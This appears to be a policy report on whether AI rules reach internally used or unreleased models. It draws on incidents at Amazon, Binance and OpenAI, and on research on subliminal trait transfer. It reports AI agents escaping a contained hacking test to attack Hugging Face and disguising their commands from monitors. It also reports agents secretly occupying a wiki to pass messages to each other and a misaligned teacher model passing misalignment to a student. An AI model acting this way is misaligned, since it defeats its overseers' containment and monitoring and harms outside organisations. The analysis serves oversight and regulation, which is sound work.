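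Amazon has a stronger argument when it says that people make such mistakes too. Suppose agents make 80% of all software changes and play a part in two of every ten outages. People would then make 20% of the changes and account for the other eight outages, so agents would be safer per change. The published accounts omit the figures needed for this comparison, so we can't tell from them whether the agents made outages more or less likely.

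The documented harm from Kiro was small. In October 2025, however, a fault in conventional, non-AI automation at AWS disrupted Snapchat, banks and many other services around the world. The public had never used the faulty software. An AI agent with similar permissions could in principle do as much damage, though this is conjecture.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance published a preliminary account on 3 November, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) gives many of the details.

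| Date | What happened | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a tampered installer, which exposed information about his colleagues | He had been looking for an AI coding product |
| September | A second engineer ran a coding test from a fake employer on his work computer | None |
| 20 October | The attackers reached the computers of two wallet engineers and found a credential for deploying software | They used Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers |
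| 29 October | The attackers ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers | None |

In the theft, five of Binance's wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and other currencies followed.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their software, but his own account gives that explanation little support. The engineer who was infected in June had clicked a malicious advertisement and received a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common installer that has nothing to do with AI. The same trick would have worked on someone looking for almost any developer tool. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead told Yahoo Finance that AI makes hacking much easier, according to 24/7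 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Zhao's claim is about hacking in general, and the published account of this theft does not show that the thieves used AI themselves.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice was to run unknown code on a disposable virtual machine, so he does not seem to be fitting the story to his product.

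A fourth explanation is excessive permissions. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said in late November that the company had loosened some employees' access during its AI push that year. According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), she linked the theft to overly broad access granted for internal AI tools, but investigators had not established the final technical cause. If she is right, introducing AI made the theft easier, even if the theft required no advanced AI capabilities.

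Too little is public to settle the dispute. Before the theft, Binance had described several tools that only its staff could use, including one for building AI assistants without writing code. It does not appear to have said which tools the attackers used or what those tools could access. We also don't know whether the attackers could have reached the two computers another way. Binance has invited three outside security companies to carry out audits, which may resolve some of these questions.

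The loss is well documented, whatever its cause. By early November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, which left roughly $3.5 billion missing. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, but it suspended withdrawals after the theft and did not announce that it had restored them until 26 November.

If there was only a 10% chance that the theft would have failed without the AI tools, their expected share of the missing money would be about $350 million. Nobody would have inferred a risk that large from any plausible number of staff accounts.

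### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text written by another model, called the teacher. A few engineers might use a teacher to produce training data for a chatbot that millions of people later use. If the teacher has a hidden flaw, checking the data might not stop it from spreading to the chatbot.

Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned an animal.

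The same method passed on a more worrying trait, misalignment. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave seriously misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time.

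The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some data, that step is, to a first approximation, proportional to JᵀJΔ, where J describes how the outputs on those data change with the weights. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, even if the data have nothing to do with the trait. This guarantee no longer holds when the starting weights differ.

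This gives some experimental support to the fear that an in-house model could pass its flaws to a successor, but only under certain conditions. A company that builds several products from one base model is exposed to the effect. These hidden signals pose much less risk when a company trains a successor from scratch, although visible errors in the data can still spread. No one seems to have traced a harm to the public to this mechanism. The idea that a model might deliberately use it to preserve its aims is conjecture.

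### Which tiers would they fall in?

A threshold based on number of users would put all of these systems in the bottom tier, at least as their owners used them. Kiro is also a commercial product, but its outside customers were not involved in the outage. The EU's AI Act, which relies on intended purpose, would do little better.

| System | Count of users | Likely position under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
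| Biological design tool | Bottom tier | Outside the Act if built solely for research, otherwise minimal risk |
| Amazon's coding agent | Bottom tier for internal use | Minimal risk, unless it serves as a safety component |
| Binance's internal AI tools | Bottom tier | Minimal risk, unless staff use them for a listed purpose such as hiring |
| Teacher model | Bottom tier | Depends on its own capabilities and release, and not on its student's users |

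Cloud services can count as critical digital infrastructure under the Act, but an agent that repairs a cost-tracking tool is not a safety component. Biological tools are also unlikely to fall in the tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Most do only one kind of task, and even ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold.

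Canada's directive would not cover these uses, even if it applied to companies, because none of them contributes to an administrative decision about a client. The American memorandum could cover a coding agent, but only if a federal agency uses it.

A system in a low AI tier can still be regulated under other laws. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, licensed crypto exchanges and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, whether or not those systems use AI. European supervisors also oversee AWS as a critical supplier to those firms. For an outage or a theft, these rules may matter more than the AI Act's tiers. There is no close equivalent for biological design tools, because laws on weapons and pathogens mostly regulate dangerous materials and what people do with them, rather than the software.

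The teacher model is the easiest of these systems to overlook. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which might show that another model wrote some of it. But a summary could not reveal a trait that the researchers' filters had failed to remove from the data. Testers could find the trait by examining the student's behaviour before release, if they knew what to look for.

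## Do frontier AI laws reach models that are never released?

California and New York laws expressly cover how developers use their most powerful models in-house. The EU's AI Act may cover this too, but lawyers disagree, and even a broad reading leaves out much of the testing a model goes through before anyone uses it for real work.

### When duties begin in the EU

A provider's duties under the AI Act begin with one of two events. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

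Article 2 covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. A model is what training produces, while a system combines a model with the interface, tools and permissions that let it act. The difference matters because a frontier developer's main duties concern models. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. If an in-house research agent counted only as a system, it would probably be minimal-risk, like Amazon's coding agent, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

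The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

These exclusions may protect companies that keep their models private better than universities that publish theirs. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish code and models with their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. A doctoral student who shares a small model could therefore face legal questions that a company avoids by not releasing a much stronger one.

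### The argument that in-house use counts

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act covers most in-house use. Suppose, for example, that a company connects a new general-purpose model to its source code and lets 200 engineers in Dublin work with it.

The model and its connections form an AI system, because the Act's definition does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. The company has put this system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. A model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service, according to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles. Article 55 then applies if the model poses systemic risk, even though no customer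 has ever used it.

Pistillo thinks few important uses would fall outside this argument. A model that automates research needs access to code, data and computing power, and that access makes it part of a system. Apollo Research adds that Article 2(8) seems to confirm his interpretation, since the exclusion for testing ends once a system goes into service.

It would be simpler to read "placing on the market" as including a company's use of a model in its own business. European Commission guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples include a model used for internal processes. But Pistillo doubts that the phrase can naturally mean this, and admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between the Act's two events.

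He also points out that if in-house models and the systems built on them were excluded, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal software but not its strongest models, which could do the most damage. He acknowledges the possible reply that lawmakers gave providers of general-purpose models lighter duties in general and may have accepted such differences.

### The argument against

The strongest reply starts with the wording of Article 2, where a single sentence covers both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models. This suggests that the difference was deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the exclusion never ends for a model that a company never puts on the market.

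A recital is also a weak basis for a legal duty. Pistillo cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. A court could therefore use Recital 97 to resolve a doubt about what "placing on the market" means, but not to create a duty that Article 2 leaves out.

In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying also reads the law as imposing duties on models only if they are placed on the market. Zhang calls this a structural loophole but accepts that the law is open to interpretation.

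The best answer to this objection is in another part of Recital 97, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawmakers would have had no reason to write that exemption if in-house use never counted. The exemption also separates harmless internal uses from enabling ones quite well. A model that summarises staff meetings would be exempt, while one that writes the code for the company's next product might not be.

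Pistillo's reading is therefore better for in-house models that help to build products, but no court appears to have ruled on it. A provider's own use must also be "in the Union", and it is unclear what that means for a company whose researchers all work in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU had access to the system or used its output.

### The model that attacked Hugging Face

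On the narrower reading, Article 55 did not apply to the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls this a gap in Europe's reporting rules.

The broader reading does not clearly cover the model either. Pistillo regards research and testing before internal deployment as outside the Act, and the agents were taking a hacking test. If OpenAI employees had already given the model real work, with tools and access to company systems, it would count as being on the market, and a later test would not change that. If OpenAI had only tested it, the exclusion in Article 2(8) would still apply.

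OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for scientific research, because it had trained the model for persistence and collaboration and was training and using other models derived from it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, interpret the exemption as covering systems built for science, such as deliberately flawed models that safety researchers study. They think using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

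The agents' escape may fall outside the exemption in Article 2(8), which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. This suggests a trial that the tester plans, whereas OpenAI had forbidden the agents internet access. One could still argue that a test is taking place in the real world when agents run commands on another company's servers.

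A literal reading would therefore perversely impose legal duties on a developer that openly tested a system in real conditions but not on one that lost control of a laboratory test.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a simpler case because OpenAI sells it. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, so Article 55 should apply to that part of the incident whatever the status of the research model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone would not involve a product on sale.

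Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house puts it beyond the Act. She thinks the question especially matters for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves without human help, because companies often do that kind of work internally. The broader reading is also most convincing for these systems, since a model that builds a future product is not merely being tested.

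### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it in full. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable.

Several of the Code's measures suit in-house models well. A signatory's report on a model must describe how people have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how the company intends to develop it over the next six months. The Code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Giving a model new tools or more computing power, as OpenAI did for some agents in its hacking test, can be a reason to reassess it.

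But the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. A company that plans to sell a model has to manage its risks during development, while one that plans to keep an equally dangerous model for itself has the same duty only if an argument like Pistillo's succeeds. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and take fewer precautions there.

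The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the five-day deadline applied, the company had to report by 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI disclosed the events to both the AI Office and the public.

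Incidents without obvious damage are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when.

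OpenAI did not file a formal report on another episode, the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### What the AI Office has done so far

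The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

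In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The questions on security include whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

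Virkkunen described the requests on 9 October at a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission had convened the meeting to discuss models escaping control, whether humans can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

The office is already asking about work done before release, but it is still unclear whether the Act applies to that work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 91 lets the office demand documents from any provider of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they sell, so the office might learn a great deal about one of their unreleased models and still be unable to show that the company had duties concerning it. A laboratory that sold no models could dispute the request itself by arguing that it is not a provider.

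The Commission does not appear to have published a view on whether Article 55 covered OpenAI's research model. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover technology still in testing.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties on internal use apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on the number of users.

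Release still affects what the public learns, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it "deploys" a model, meaning before it makes the model available to someone outside the company. Separate duties cover internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. The table follows Kwon and Casper's account of the two laws.

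| Duty of large developers | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | The same |
| Review of risk assessments | When deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house | The same |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
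| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Registration | None | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No provisions |

A developer cannot escape these laws simply by keeping a model to itself, which settles the question that is still open in the EU. But neither law defines "extensively". If twelve researchers used a model to run 10,000 agents around the clock, a developer that counted employees could call this limited use, while one that counted computing power or actions could hardly do so. If companies interpret the word by counting users, audience will again determine which models get a review.

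California's three-month reporting schedule is also flexible, because a developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The office receives summaries of the developer's assessments, not the underlying test results.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Most of it requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did not come close to that. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, and the test measured hacking rather than deception, so the law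 could cover the attack. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the disguised commands showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Illinois has since passed a similar law. According to Huxiu, development is one of its triggers, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment.

### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers to give federal officials access to their code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would apply to anyone developing an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Kwon and Casper think this could include a company that uses a system only to automate its own research.

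The bill's ban on deployment is much narrower, because it covers only systems that a developer lets out of its own custody. A company that ignored officials could not release the system, but this would not penalize a company that never intended to release it. Officials would also have to know about the system before they could ask for anything. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, unless an employee spoke up or the company later released it.

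The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The Trump administration has created its own framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration has not published the framework, and it is unclear which models it covers.

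### Have the gaps narrowed?

At the start of 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these rules: their scope is unclear, assessments at fixed points cannot keep up with constantly changing systems, and regulators lack information about what companies run internally. They attribute all three gaps to laws written for products that a company finishes before selling.

The EU has made little progress on scope. Lawyers have considered the attack as a real case and reached different conclusions. California has been clearer from the start, but its statute still doesn't define "extensively". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

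Companies still change in-house models faster than they assess them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new before the next summary. The eight weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI could also fall between two quarterly summaries. The Code of Practice handles this better because changes to a model can trigger a new assessment, but the provider decides whether a change is large enough.

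Regulators have gained most in their ability to get information. The AI Office can now demand documents, and has already done so. It can also fine a company that supplies incomplete or misleading ones. New York's register will show officials which companies to question, although it will not list the models those companies use internally. But the most important facts about this year's incidents came from companies, victims or outside researchers. None of the monitoring in place detected the agents on the German wiki.

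Singer and colleagues describe California's law as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the statute for independently checking a company's summaries. The Carnegie report partly concedes the practical problem, concluding that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report's contributors have varied experience of the subject, but some have a stake in it. One now works at the state office that receives the summaries, and another at Anthropic.

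Other dangerous industries give regulators much earlier access. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans before testing a medicine on people. The outside assessors OpenAI invited to work on its premises in November come closer to this model, but no frontier AI law requires OpenAI to keep them there. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

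### Suing after the damage

American states are also using investigations and lawsuits. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. California sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result.

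OpenAI may be able to rebut these allegations. The case is still a useful test because the state's complaint concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models and does not depend on whether it released them. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to contain models that no customer ever uses.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a regulatory tier, however, because they usually begin only after the harm has occurred, and a state cannot sue over an attack that nobody has detected.

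## Which other triggers would work better?

The main alternatives to audience as a trigger are a system's decision impact, its permissions, the capabilities of the underlying model, the compute used to train it, and the size of the company that built it.

### How to measure each one

The EU and Canada estimate decision impact from documents, using a list of purposes or a questionnaire. An agency could also measure it in a trial. Suppose caseworkers write down a provisional decision on each of 1,000 benefit claims, then see a program's score and change 50 of those decisions, or 5%. If the office handles 200,000 claims a year and each is worth 2,000 euros, the program determines who gets 20 million euros a year. That figure is the amount at stake, and the harm may be far smaller because some of the changes will be improvements. Such a trial takes time, but the results make it harder for an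 agency to dismiss an influential score as mere advice.

A permissions trigger would start with an inventory of what a system can read, change or run. The tier could then depend on the most damaging thing the system could do without a person's approval, such as deleting a database or transferring money. Companies already have much of this information because their computers enforce the permissions. But an inventory would not have shown the internet access that OpenAI's agents gained without permission, so a regulator would also want evidence that someone had tried to break out of the system's isolation and failed. A company might also divide dangerous permissions among several agents that pass work to one another.

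According to Caputo and colleagues, capability tests are already the usual basis for managing the risks of advanced models, partly because they are fairly simple to run. Some tests measure general skills such as mathematics, on the assumption that these carry over to dangerous subjects. Others measure a particular danger, such as how much more a model helps someone make a biological agent than an ordinary internet search does. Both kinds give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to use it. Abilities can also be uneven, so a model that fails an easy task may still manage a more dangerous one.

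Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after deployment. Before training, developers can only estimate a system's capabilities, and METR calls for better forecasts at that stage. A trigger applied this early would cover a model long before it had an audience.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, without testing the model. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold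 misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. It also doesn't count computing power used after training, such as the extra power OpenAI gave some agents in its hacking test.

The last option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. The duties could then cover everything a large developer does, including unfinished models, internal agents and security. Accountants can check spending, although a company might label research as product work or move it to a partner.

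A second way to measure research is by the computing power it uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their AI chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one of their examples, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, for example by using chips outside the audited system or mislabelling research. They designed the method to verify a slowdown, but it could also show which developers are large enough to regulate.

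### The same five cases

The chatbot in the table below is a service like ChatGPT, limited here to conversation. The benefit tool gives caseworkers a score, the biological tool is one that RAND Europe and its partner rated Red, and the internal agent can change live systems, as Amazon's Kiro could. "Caught" means the trigger would put the system in a high tier before any harm occurred.

| Trigger | Mass-market chatbot | Benefit-scoring tool | Unreleased OpenAI model | Biological design tool | Internal agent |
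|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Caught | Missed | Missed | Uncertain | Missed |
| Decision impact | Uncertain | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Permissions | Missed | Uncertain | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Model capability | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Uncertain |
| Training compute | Caught | Missed | Uncertain | Missed | Uncertain |
| Developer size | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Uncertain |

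Triggers based on audience, developer size, model capability and compute would all cover the chatbot, because it has a huge audience and a large developer built it on a very capable model with a lot of compute. All four might miss a small but dangerous companion app that runs on an older model. It is unclear whether a trigger based on decision impact would cover the chatbot, which makes no official decisions, though people act on what it tells them about medicines and money. A trigger based on permissions might not cover a chatbot that can only reply, because it has few permissions.

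Decision impact is the only trigger that clearly catches the benefit-scoring tool. The tool needs little compute and no dangerous skills, and the agency that runs it may spend nothing on AI research. A permissions trigger would catch the tool if it can stop payments, which is a dangerous permission, but not if it only writes a score in a file.

A test of hacking skill would have caught OpenAI's research model if OpenAI had the result before it set thousands of agents to work. A trigger based on developer size would have caught it without a test. A compute trigger is harder to judge because OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's training compute. The model was about the same scale as one OpenAI sells, so it was probably above the EU's threshold, but it may have been below California's. Triggers based on agents' permissions or on decisions about people's rights or benefits could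 have missed it, because the agents' permissions were narrow on paper and they made no such decisions.

Capability tests catch the biological tool only if they cover biology. Most biological tools use too little compute to reach a threshold written for general-purpose models, and many come from universities or small companies. The tool only produces a design, so triggers based on permissions and decisions miss it. An audience trigger may or may not catch it, because anyone can download some of these tools but few people do.

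The internal agent is dangerous mainly because of its permissions. Deleting the wrong environment takes little skill, so a capability test might not detect the danger. If the agent runs on a very large model, a compute threshold could apply, but the duties would fall on the model's developer rather than the company that gave the agent access to live systems. A trigger based on research spending would cover Amazon but probably not Binance.

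Decision impact, permissions and capability together catch all five cases, and no two triggers are enough. However, five cases are too few to show how often each trigger would be right, and four of them illustrate the weaknesses of audience as a trigger.

The table also omits false alarms. If the museum chatbot ran on a frontier model, triggers based on capability and compute could put it in the same high tier as the model. A permissions trigger might catch a meeting assistant because it can read everyone's email, and an entity trigger would cover a big developer's canteen app. Lawmakers can reduce the burden of false alarms by assigning each duty to whoever controls the risk it addresses. The model's developer would test for hacking skill once, and the museum would only have to record which model it uses.

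### What companies could disclose about in-house models

Once an in-house model meets a trigger, the rules still have to specify what scrutiny it gets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers could report to the public and to regulators.

They define an internally deployed model by what it does. The definition covers any model that performs "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. It excludes an assistant that only summarises staff meetings, even at a frontier company, so the rule places little burden on harmless internal tools.

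| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of research skill, and their share of in-house computing |
| Usage | Their tasks, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work experts review |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

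If companies find the full list too demanding, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: which behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how the model differs from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is especially useful because outsiders can use it to estimate how many flaws remain. In the earlier example of an in-house model that introduces about 36 unnoticed flaws a year, expert review of half the changes would leave about 18, if the reviewers missed nothing.

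The list also includes the number of employees with access, as evidence of insider risk. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are running at once but gave this a lower priority. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that at least the number of agents should rank higher.

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to a section in each system card, because a report tied to releases can omit work that never leads to a released product. Someone would have to define a significant change, and one suggestion is any change that invalidates the company's previous argument that the model is safe.

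Openness has drawbacks. A sudden shift of computing power to internal research could reveal a new training run and prompt rivals to speed up. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. They also mention that companies may avoid looking for faults they would have to report, which this arrangement doesn't prevent. They have not estimated how much staff time reporting would take, but they expect most of it to go into setting up the first report.

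A company could also understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive is weak, because published claims create a record that others can use later. That gives limited reassurance, since a false record harms the company only if someone discovers the truth. Giving outsiders access provides better evidence. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

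### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A company can keep using a model while writing a report about it, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to impose a waiting period as well (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. Companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

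*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), by a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the details of Amodei's plan. The wait would apply to any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Others have proposed different waits.

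| Proposal | Length | Start of the wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Using the model to make future models more capable |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | The same |
| annawang's rule | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the model's fingerprint | All internal use except safety testing |
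| Patel's rule | 90 days | Public release | Using the model to build its successor |

The third comes from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Under its rule, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the developer could not test one version and then use another. The developer could continue training during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

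Amodei's version is easier to evade because it forbids a purpose, and a company could describe the same experiment as safety research or product work. This is also the main difficulty in sorting jobs for a compute audit. With annawang's rule, an inspector would only have to determine whether staff had used the model for anything besides safety testing. A company might still try to stay below the threshold by improving its models in small steps. annawang's rule addresses this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, so the small steps add up.

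The broader ban is also more burdensome, because employees could not use a new model even to summarise a meeting. They could still use the previous model, so most office work would suffer little. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a company needs a new model to stop another that is already causing damage.

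Critics mostly complain that the waits are too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by only 37 days if the company kept to it throughout. The delay is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

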